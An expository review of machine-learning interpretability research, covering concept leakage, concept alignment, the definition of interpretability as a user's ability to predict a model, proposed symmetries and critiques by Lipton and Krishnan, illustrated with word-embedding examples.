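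Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that leakage can be severe even when people supply the concept labels. They trained models to predict the gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes in photographs. On their leakage scale from 0 to 1, a model trained with human labels scored 0.41, and one trained with labels from a vision-language model scored 0.92. Both models predicted gender very well. In a test with artificial shapes, a model trained with machine-made labels scored 0.96 for its answers but only 0.31 for its concepts, while one trained with expert labels scored 0.99 on both. Correct answers are therefore poor evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

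### When leakage might be harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything a model needs. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information while the effect of each named concept stays in a known part of the representation. A person can then correct a named concept and get the expected result.

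In one experiment, a model that identified bird species from only 22 named concepts was 48 percent accurate. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed coordinates, reached 73 percent and recognised the named concepts about as well. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the second model's five largest weights were on the same concepts as the first model's, about the same overlap as between two training runs of the first model. Without training the second model to identify the species correctly when all the named concepts were set to their correct values, the overlap fell to 2.0.

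The named concepts therefore seem to keep their role, but they can't account for most of the 25-point improvement, which presumably comes from the unnamed coordinates. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that no model can explain everything with an incomplete list of concepts. But the restricted model's concepts account for its whole decision, even when the decision is wrong.

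Leakage is a more serious problem for someone trying to remove a concept. In the word example, an auditor could delete a coordinate named "maleness" and still leave 0.3 times maleness in "royalty". Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, report a similar effect in BERT's vectors for short biographies. They looked for the part of the space that represents gender using two methods, logistic regression and LEACE, which was designed for erasing concepts. Each method found a part that predicted gender as well as the full vectors did. After they removed the part found by logistic regression, a new classifier could still predict gender from what remained. Removing the part found by LEACE left almost no information about gender. They conclude that the part of a space that represents a concept may not be unique.

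### Concepts that influence one another

Heating a piece of metal can change its colour, so changing the temperature can also change the coordinate for colour. Marconato and colleagues still count the coordinates as aligned, because the colour coordinate changes in response to the colour. If someone holds the colour fixed, changing the temperature no longer affects that coordinate.

Marconato and colleagues also allow a block of coordinates to represent a block of concepts. For example, a machine might describe an object's position by its angle and distance from a point, while a person thinks of left–right and up–down. The person can then name the whole block "position". The first condition now applies to blocks instead of single coordinates, and the second requires the person to be able to follow and reverse the transformation between the two descriptions. A block that mixed nose shape with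 sky colour would probably be too confusing. What people can follow depends on their knowledge and abilities, so the researchers suggest testing it in user studies.

The royalty coordinate can be aligned for a different reader if one of that reader's concepts influences another. Under some old rules of succession, sons came before daughters, so a genealogist might have a concept of "claim to the throne" that happens to equal royalty plus 0.3 times maleness. Changing maleness would change the claim, and the coordinate would change with it. If the claim were held fixed, changing maleness would not change the coordinate. The genealogist could correctly name the coordinate "claim to the throne", but it would still mix two concepts for someone who thinks only in terms of royalty and gender.

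Alignment covers changes that a person makes to the concepts, but not changes made directly to the machine's coordinates. If a machine's temperature and colour coordinates aren't linked, someone can raise the temperature coordinate without affecting the colour coordinate, even though heating the metal would change both properties. Marconato and colleagues therefore describe a stronger condition, a form of causal abstraction. It requires that changing a concept and then translating the result into coordinates gives the same outcome as translating the change into coordinates and then computing its effects in the machine. A plain word table has no links between coordinates, so editing one number in a row never changes another. *From Black-box to Causal-box* reports a related limitation, that concept-based predictors cannot, in general, be used to determine what would have happened if something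 had been different.

### Changing one concept of a word

A program can redraw an object with only its colour changed, but a fixed word table has no entry for "king" with only its gender changed. The closest substitute is a minimal pair such as "king" and "queen", the kind of pair that Park and colleagues used to define concepts. But the two words can differ in other ways, so a gap of 0.3 between them on a coordinate may not come from gender. Averaging over many gender pairs would help if their other differences varied from pair to pair.

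Most concepts, including truthfulness, have few or no such pairs. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a forum post about language models, raises the question of what a well-defined intervention on truthfulness would be.

Researchers could instead ask people to rate many words on many concepts, then estimate how a coordinate changes with one rating while the others stay the same. For the royalty coordinate, a linear regression on "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" would recover the weights of 1 and 0.3 exactly. If every royal word were male and every other word female, no regression could separate the two concepts. The method also adjusts only for the concepts that people rated.

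A more direct intervention would change the text the table is learned from. Researchers could invent a word, write sentences in which it means a male ruler, and then rewrite them so that it means a female ruler. For each version, they would fit a vector for the new word while keeping all other vectors fixed, so that the axes could not rotate. The difference between the two vectors would be the effect of changing gender in the sentences. This could work for concepts without minimal pairs, though someone would still have to judge whether the rewrite changed only one concept.

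### Is alignment necessary or sufficient?

Marconato and colleagues do not think alignment guarantees understanding. People can still misread an explanation made of aligned concepts because they are inattentive, confused or overloaded with information. The eight apartment-price coefficients probably caused such overload.

Alignment also doesn't guarantee that a classifier's coefficients make sense, because several coordinates may follow the same concept, as the two animal coordinates did.

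Marconato and colleagues expect that an approximate match will usually be enough, since people often communicate successfully even when they disagree slightly about what words mean. They add that only the concepts used in an explanation need to match. If an explanation of why apples are ripe uses "red" but not "blue", only "red" has to match the person's concept. How much mismatch is acceptable depends on the use. The maleness in the royalty coordinate might not matter to someone sorting history books, but it would matter to someone checking for gender bias.

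*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) belongs to a line of work that defines interpretability by a user's ability to predict the model. It uses alignment to choose among several equally valid translations between the model and the user. However, what makes a concept interpretable is still unresolved. Debole and colleagues, who include all three people who proposed the 2023 framework, call finding formal conditions for it "a difficult open problem".

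### Measuring alignment

Measuring alignment requires judgements from the person whose concepts are being matched. If the coordinates are already aligned with $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts, matching them takes only a number of examples proportional to $\ell$, because the person has to change each concept only once. If the relation between coordinates and concepts is complicated, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching could take up to $2^\ell$ examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. Labels from crowdworkers or language models are easier to obtain but may not reflect a particular person's concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest starting with such labels and then adjusting the model with a few from the person.

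One possible score, linear DCI, uses a linear model to predict the concepts from the coordinates and checks whether each coordinate helps predict only one concept. According to Marconato and colleagues, a perfect score implies both conditions, but a coordinate that varies nonlinearly with its concept can score badly. Linear DCI can also give the worse score to the wrong coordinate. Suppose a table has a mixed royalty coordinate $M_1$ and a pure maleness coordinate $M_2$, where royalty equals $M_1 - 0.3M_2$ and maleness equals $M_2$. The pure coordinate scores worse because the model uses it to predict both concepts, while it uses the mixed coordinate to predict only royalty.

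Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure the two conditions separately. For the first, they would change the other concepts and see whether the coordinate changes. For the second, they suggest using a rank correlation to compare differences in the concept with differences in the coordinates. This measure is also imperfect. If concept values of 0, 1 and 3 produce coordinate values of 0, 10 and 11, the coordinate always rises with the concept, but the rank correlation between the differences is only 0.5. Marconato and colleagues know of no existing measure that suits concepts that influence one another.

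Comparing matched words would be a simple way to check the first condition for a word table. In each pair of equally royal words in the table above ("king" and "queen", "prince" and "princess", "man" and "woman"), the male word is 0.3 higher, so the coordinate doesn't measure only royalty. A test that only compared royal with non-royal words would miss this and give the coordinate a perfect score, because every royal word ranks higher than every non-royal word.

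Few studies have tested whether measures of this kind agree with people's judgements. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.95 between disentanglement and interpretability in recommender systems, but a program calculated both scores. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people took part in a study that included naming a model's concepts from sets of images. As in the naming test by Madsen and colleagues, participants worked from fixed examples and had no controls for changing them.

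A word version of the name transfer game could give one group a coordinate's top words and another group the coordinate's values for matched pairs of words. Both groups would name the coordinate and predict its values for new words. With the royalty coordinate, the first group would probably predict the same value for "emperor" and "empress", while the second could use the pairs to predict a higher value for "emperor".

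## Interpretability as a user's ability to predict the model

A person can know the right name for every coordinate and still not know what a classifier will do with them. The 2025 paper *Foundations of Interpretable Models* therefore defines a function as interpretable to a user if the user can predict its outputs. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo had already suggested in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The 2025 definition states this as a mathematical condition and adds a translation between the model's terms and the user's. The idea of a translation comes from logic, where Tarski and colleagues had called one theory interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second.

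### Two routes to the same answer

Call the function $m$, the user's own way of predicting $h$, and the translation into the user's terms $\tau$. The function is interpretable to that user, through that translation, if for every input $x$

$$h(\tau(x)) = \tau(m(x)).$$

Inference equivariance requires that translating the machine's input and then predicting the answer gives the user the same result as translating the answer the machine computes. One can draw this as a square, with the machine's input at the top left and its output at the top right. The top arrow is the machine's computation, the bottom arrow is the user's prediction, and the arrows down the sides are translations. The condition holds if the diagram "commutes", meaning that both routes from the top left to the bottom right always end at the same answer.

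Suppose a classifier looks up a word's two coordinates and flags the word if both are 1. Someone has named the coordinates "animal" and "dangerous". The user decides whether a word fits each name and expects a flag if it fits both.

| Word | Coordinates | Classifier | User's judgement | User's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | (1, 1) | flag | animal, dangerous | flag |
| sheep | (1, 0) | no flag | animal, not dangerous | no flag |
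| hurricane | (0, 1) | no flag | not an animal, dangerous | no flag |
| sofa | (0, 0) | no flag | neither | no flag |
| deer | (1, 1) | flag | animal, not dangerous | no flag |

The user's predictions match the model's output for the first four words but not for "deer". The second coordinate measures how wild something is, but whoever named it had seen only its top words, such as "tiger", "cobra" and "hurricane", which fit both "wild" and the name they chose. The label is misleading in the same way as "shall". If the user learns that the coordinate means "wild", all five predictions match.

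The error shows up only because the user judges the word itself. If a screen displayed (1, 1) for "deer" under the headings "animal" and "dangerous", the user would correctly predict a flag but wrongly conclude that deer are dangerous. This classifier also treats its two coordinates alike, so a user who swapped the headings would still predict every answer from the numbers. *Foundations* has a similar example in which "zero" and "one" exchange meanings and the diagram still commutes. Correct predictions can't show which name belongs to which coordinate, and the framework relies on concept alignment to establish this.

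### Consequences of the definition

Every function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some method of prediction will make the diagram commute, but a particular user may be unable to carry out either.

Predicting the model is too easy if there are no limits on how its inputs and outputs are translated. A user could translate every output as "an answer" and never be wrong. Or the translation of the input could itself do the classification, turning "wolf" directly into "flag", so that the user only has to repeat it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result by Sutter and colleagues about a different framework, causal abstraction. In that framework, any explanation can be mapped onto any model unless one assumes that the model's representations are linear.

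Interpretability also comes in degrees. The classifier above is partly interpretable to the user who thinks the second coordinate means "dangerous", because the diagram commutes for four of the five words. *Foundations* does not define a score for the degree of interpretability. The obvious score, the share of correct predictions, depends on which words are counted. If a classifier flags only 2 percent of a vocabulary, a user who always predicts "no flag" is right for 98 percent of the words without knowing anything about the classifier.

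A naive check of whether a user can predict a model takes exponentially many steps. Correct predictions on a sample of inputs don't guarantee correct predictions elsewhere, so a complete check has to cover every possible input. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. *Foundations* wrongly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around $10^{80}$ (an image of 17 by 17 pixels would exceed it). A complete check is still impractical, because a computer checking a billion images per second would need about 40 trillion years.

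Finally, some translations are unsound. If the user translated both 0 and 1 on the first coordinate as "animal", then "wolf" and "hurricane" would both become "animal, dangerous". The classifier flags only one of them, so any prediction based on that description would be wrong for the other.

### Checking concepts instead of inputs

To make checking feasible, *Foundations* replaces the $D$ features of the input $X$ with a smaller set of $K$ variables $C$ that keeps the information relevant to the answer $Y$. In terms of mutual information, $I(Y;C) \approx I(Y;X)$. Once the user knows $C$, the rest of the input must also add nothing:

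$$I(Y; X_j \mid C) = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } X_j \text{ outside } C.$$

Suppose a review classifier bases its decision entirely on ten yes-or-no facts about the review, such as whether it praises the acting. These facts have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. Two reviews with the same combination must get the same decision, even if their wording is very different, so a user who checks the decision for one also knows it for the other.

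The variables also need meanings that survive translation. *Foundations* defines a concept as a set of sentences $T$ and a set of objects $M$ that determine each other. Let $\beta(T)$ be all the objects for which every sentence in $T$ is true, and $\gamma(M)$ all the sentences that are true of every object in $M$. The pair is a concept if

$$M = \beta(T) \quad\text{and}\quad T = \gamma(M).$$

In an example with the objects sparrow, penguin, bat and salmon and the sentences "is a bird", "lays eggs" and "flies", the sentence "is a bird" is true of the sparrow and the penguin. Both also lay eggs, so the concept consists of these two birds and both sentences, not "is a bird" alone. Adding "flies" gives a narrower concept whose only object is the sparrow.

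A translation is sound if it applies to the same objects as the original. Translating "is a bird" into French as "est un oiseau" is sound, but translating it as "vole" ("flies") is not, because penguins are birds that don't fly. By this standard, "dangerous" is an unsound name for a coordinate that is 1 for "deer". *Foundations* extends the definition to uncertain cases by giving each object a probability of belonging to the concept. Many word vectors would need a further step because their values are not probabilities. Templeton's weights, for example, can be negative.

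### The theorem on bounded checking

*Foundations* proves that a user can verify inference equivariance in fewer than $\exp(D)$ steps if and only if the answer depends on the input only through a lossless set of $K < D$ variables, and the translation is sound for each variable and for the answer. In the proof, sound translation lets the user interpret the variables one at a time, and $K$ yes-or-no variables have at most $2^K$ combinations, where $2^K < \exp(K) < \exp(D)$.

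The number of cases can fall further if the calculation breaks into small steps. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, a full table has 1,048,576 rows. If the classifier instead combines them two at a time, it needs 19 steps with four possible inputs each, and a user could check all 76 cases. The user would also have to understand the result of each intermediate step.

The "if" half of the theorem is straightforward, but the "only if" half is too strong. Read literally, the bound excludes very little, because a table of $D$ yes-or-no inputs has $2^D$ rows, already fewer than $\exp(D)$. A user who knows the form of the function can also save steps without compression. Suppose a classifier adds a fixed score for each word in a text, and the user knows this and predicts the same way. The two will agree on every possible text once they agree on the starting value and each word's score. With a vocabulary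 of 30,000 words, that takes 30,001 comparisons, even if every word matters. The "only if" half therefore holds only for a user who goes through the table row by row without knowing anything about the function's form.

The proof's count of $2^K$ also leaves out any checks of the step from the input to the concepts, even though *Foundations* requires the program's concepts to match the user's for every input. In the review example, a user could check all 1,024 combinations of concepts and still not know whether the program correctly detects praise for the acting in a sarcastic review.

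This gap matters because any deterministic classifier can trivially meet the compression condition if the only variable is its own verdict. The verdict contains everything relevant to the answer, takes up very little space and has a clear meaning, "positive" or "negative". A table from verdict to verdict has two rows, and the user can verify both without being able to predict the verdict on any review. The theorem reduces the work only if the user can reliably judge the concepts from the text.

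### Four symmetries

About five months later, the same five researchers and two others expanded the definition in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026). They now consider a user's ability to predict a model essential but not sufficient, partly because a user can predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves internally. They want a definition that engineers can test and design for, and they propose that an interpretable model has four symmetries, meaning that certain transformations leave something important about it unchanged.

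1. Inference equivariance remains, with one difference. The user now has a whole class of possible "mental models", and at least one of them must give the same predictions as the machine.
2. Information invariance requires a summary $Z$ of the input that keeps all the information about the answer, so that $I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X)$, while containing far less information overall. It makes checking affordable.
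3. Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean the same thing to the user, in the sense that translation preserves each concept's set of objects. It rules out unsound translations.
4. Structural invariance requires the model's calculation to have a form the user can reason about. For some users this might mean a linear model, and for others a monotone one, in which raising an input never lowers the output.

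The last two requirements exclude some models that people often call interpretable. A small decision tree that splits on the brightness of single pixels is easy to follow but fails concept closure. A tree that tested whether a word's value on GloVe coordinate 57 exceeds 0.4 would fail for the same reason. Barbiero and colleagues also exclude sparse autoencoders, because the relation between their units and the model's answers has no well-defined structure. Models that recognise named concepts and then pass them to an unrestricted neural network fail too.

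Their example of structural invariance is a classifier whose answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions is true. Suppose a program rates a review as bad if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "dull". "Dull" alone counts as criticism, but "not dull" counts as praise. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the words are present and 0 otherwise, the log-odds of a bad rating could be

$$4(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) - 2,$$

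which is 2 when one word is present and −2 when neither or both are.

A student who can think only in terms of one weight per word would use the formula $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Matching the first three cases requires $b = -2$ and both weights to be 4, but the formula then gives 6 instead of −2 for a review with both words, so no choice of weights and bias gets all four ratings right. A researcher who can also include a correction for both words appearing together, such as $-8\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, can match the classifier exactly. The classifier is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

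### Why feature attribution fails

Post-hoc feature attribution methods, such as LIME, explain a finished model by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to its answer. Barbiero and colleagues argue that these methods don't satisfy information invariance, because the scores refer to the original input features and nothing guarantees a smaller set of variables that contains everything relevant. A user therefore still has to consider all possible inputs to verify that the explanations make the model predictable. For instance, LIME might give "slow" a weight of −0.3 in one review and +0.1 in the next, and a user who has seen both still can't be sure about a third.

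*Foundations* points out that explaining a model through a simpler imitation requires two diagrams to commute, one between the model and the imitation and one between the imitation and the user. If the imitation agrees with the model on 90 percent of inputs and the user predicts the imitation correctly on 90 percent, the user may predict the model correctly on only 80 percent.

Attribution can help people in practice, even though the argument shows that it provides no guarantee. LIME improved students' predictions in one of Hase and Bansal's two tasks. Using the original features isn't always a problem either, as a linear classifier's word scores show. LIME's more serious weakness is that its scores are valid only near one input.

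### Other frameworks from category theory

Barbiero and colleagues state their symmetries using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. Several related frameworks also use it but don't test interpretability by a user's predictions.

*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) defines explanations rather than interpretable models. An explanation is a set of sentences in a formal language, or an assignment of meaning that makes such sentences true. One example in the paper is the rule that anything that flies and is not an animal is a plane. The definition covers rules, feature scores and many other kinds of statement. It doesn't require that anyone can follow the sentences, so a rule with 10,000 conditions would be an explanation just as a rule with two would.

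Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, focus on a model's internal structure. They draw a model as a string diagram, in which boxes are processes and wires carry variables between them. An interpretation assigns human-friendly terms to some wires and boxes, and to particular values. In a model of images, one wire might mean "brightness", with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. The interpretation can be partial, since many parts of a model may have no meaning to people.

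A diagram whose parts have meanings can support proofs about the model. If no path leads from a coordinate to the output, for instance because its coefficient is zero, the coordinate can't affect the output. A user can know this about a classifier without being able to predict its outputs. Tull and colleagues say that linear models, decision rules, causal models and models based on conceptual spaces have diagrams of this kind. In an ordinary neural network, usually only the inputs and outputs have a meaning.

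Gauderis and colleagues go further by requiring an interpretation of the parts of the model's diagram to agree with an interpretation of what those parts compute. If a coordinate is labelled "insect" in the diagram but responds to small, moving things in general, the two interpretations conflict. The explanation of each part must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. "A mathematical function" is a true description of any part, but it is too vague to meet this requirement.

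Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. They measure length as the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and connections, plus the number needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Suppose splitting one complicated part into several simple ones saves 500 bits of description but adds 200 bits because the new parts are less familiar. The explanation becomes 300 bits shorter. If the unfamiliarity added 700 bits instead, the split would make the explanation 200 bits longer, and therefore worse.

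Gauderis and colleagues consider description length more flexible than the four symmetries, which are hard to apply to existing black-box models because those models may not have them. Description length places every model on a scale. But the length of the description needed to relate a part to human concepts depends on the person, and somebody has to specify it. They suggest a measure that assigns shorter descriptions to structures people are expected to find simple, such as sparse ones. Experiments like the word intrusion test are needed to check whether people really find them simple. Gauderis and colleagues also concede that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, so they model people poorly.

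### Applying the definition to word embeddings

A table of word vectors makes no predictions, so inference equivariance doesn't apply to it directly. It applies only when the vectors are used for a task, such as classifying reviews, and a user tries to predict the results. The same table can therefore be interpretable in one program and not in another. A user who can add up word scores might be able to predict the output of a linear classifier built on GloVe but not that of a neural network built on the same vectors.

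Testing whether a user can predict the model can also give a different verdict from testing its coordinates. Suppose the task is to find the word whose vector is closest to that of "pear". In Murphy and colleagues' dense table, the answer is another fruit, as most people could guess. The table is therefore fairly predictable for this task, although its coordinates are unreadable. Rotating it would change every coordinate but leave each word's neighbours the same, so the user's guesses would be just as good. Of the four symmetries, concept closure depends most on the choice of axes, because it concerns the meanings of the variables.

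The user can also predict a coordinate's value. The function then takes a word and returns its value on, say, coordinate 57, and the user predicts from the coordinate's name whether that value is high or low. The earlier proposal to compare a name with rival names on unseen words partly tests this ability. Testing the name "dangerous" on the word "deer", for example, would show that the name leads to a wrong prediction.

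For tasks that involve single words, a user can check every input. At five seconds per word, a vocabulary of 30,000 words would take about 42 hours. Checking every text is infeasible, because there are about $6 \times 10^{44}$ sequences of ten words from such a vocabulary, and more than $10^{38}$ combinations even if the classifier ignores word order.

Correct predictions for single words don't guarantee correct predictions for texts. Suppose a classifier scores "fabulous" 3 and "dull" and "slow" −1 each, and labels a text positive if the total is above zero. A user who knows only which words are good and which are bad will get all three words right. But for a text with all three, the user will count one good word and two bad ones and predict "negative", while the classifier will label the text positive because the total is 1. To predict texts, the user has to know the sizes of the scores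 as well as their signs.

Making the coordinates readable doesn't make the table of cases small enough to check. Templeton's vectors have 3,011 coordinates, and even if each could only be 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{906}$ combinations. Templeton's classifiers are manageable because they are linear. Structural invariance is therefore more useful than compression for this kind of model, and it depends on the classifier, not the embedding.

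### The user's mental models

The definition refers to a particular user but provides no way to find out how that user thinks. Barbiero and colleagues assume that the properties of the user's mental models, such as linearity, are already known. In the example with "not" and "dull", this means knowing in advance that the student can think only in terms of one weight per word. A real student could memorise the four possible cases, and the classifier would then be interpretable.

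Their version also requires only that the user's class of mental models contain a match, not that the user has found it. If a user can reason about any linear model, the class contains an exact copy of every linear classifier, including those whose coefficients the user has never seen. Such a classifier could have this symmetry even if the user's predictions were no better than guesses.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo wanted users to predict results "efficiently", but their formal condition doesn't specify how much time or help the user gets. Whether a linear classifier is interpretable then depends on whether the user is allowed a list of word scores and a calculator.

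In the apartment-price experiments, seeing all eight coefficients of a linear model made people worse at predicting it. If we assume that users' mental models include every linear model, the framework wrongly suggests that these people should have done well. Restricting the mental models to linear models with a few features makes the framework fit the result, but only by adjusting it to the experiment. To predict new results, researchers would need to use some models to measure what a person can reason about, then test that person on others.

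The claim that the four symmetries are enough is also unproven, and Barbiero and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They discuss the objection that interpretability may have further aspects, such as simplicity, that nobody has yet defined precisely. They reply that researchers could extend the framework by adding a symmetry or refining an existing one. This is reasonable for a young field, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any counterexample can become a reason to add a symmetry. They also ask other researchers to show which accepted properties of interpretable models follow from the four symmetries, which would be a more demanding test.

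### Is a single definition possible?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that researchers use the word "interpretability" for several different ideas. A model may be transparent because a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability), because each part has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or because the training procedure is well understood (algorithmic transparency). Lipton separates all of these from post-hoc explanations, which can be useful without revealing how a model works. People, for example, can give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

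The same word-vector model can be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. Templeton's film classifier does fairly well on decomposability, because most of its coordinates have names that make sense. It does badly on simulatability, because nobody can do the arithmetic for 3,011 coordinates in their head. Logistic regression is well understood as a training procedure, but the fastText vectors the classifier builds on are not unique. Lipton also warns that a part with a clear name can have an unstable meaning. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

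Lipton doesn't accept that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Simulatability may also come in two forms, the ability to follow a single decision and the ability to take in the whole model. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions before each answer can contain 1,023 questions in total. A person could follow one decision through that tree without being able to take in all of it.

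Inference equivariance is closest to simulatability, and the other three symmetries partly cover other notions of interpretability. Concept closure, for example, resembles decomposability. But none of the four requires training to give the same solution each time, so an embedding could satisfy them all and still have completely different coordinates after retraining.

In a 2023 machine learning textbook, Kevin Murphy goes further than Lipton and denies that a universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero and colleagues accept that this describes the field today, where researchers list desirable properties without agreeing on principles. They reply that a universal definition can still let interpretability depend on the user and the task, because three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a person.

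This answers part of the objection. "Taller than" has a precise definition, even though we need to name two people to apply it. In the same way, a definition of "interpretable to this user for this task" could be universal. But a person's class of mental models is harder to measure than their height. *Foundations* describes its definition as "not universal". Two groups could accept all four symmetries and still disagree about whether a word embedding is interpretable because they assumed different users.

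Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether a definition of interpretability is worth looking for. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a formal definition captures it. People usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. For example, an auditor who suspects a classifier of gender bias could replace "he" with "she" in thousands of texts and measure how the classifier's outputs change.

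Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of a decision from its justification. Describing which parts of a network were active is like explaining a person's decision by describing their neurons instead of their reasons. Defining interpretability as the ability to predict a model doesn't solve this problem. If a classifier rejects every job application that contains a certain surname, a user can predict those rejections perfectly, but they are still unjustified.

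Pedeferri (2021) notes in a summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, that Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept. The philosopher Will Fleisher, by contrast, argues for a unified account of transparency, interpretability and explainability, with understanding as the basic idea. There is also a practical reason to keep trying to read models, since doing so can reveal patterns no one thought to test for. The auditor who swaps "he" and "she" already suspects gender bias, but Templeton had no reason to test the film classifier for a preference for formal language before seeing one in its coefficients.
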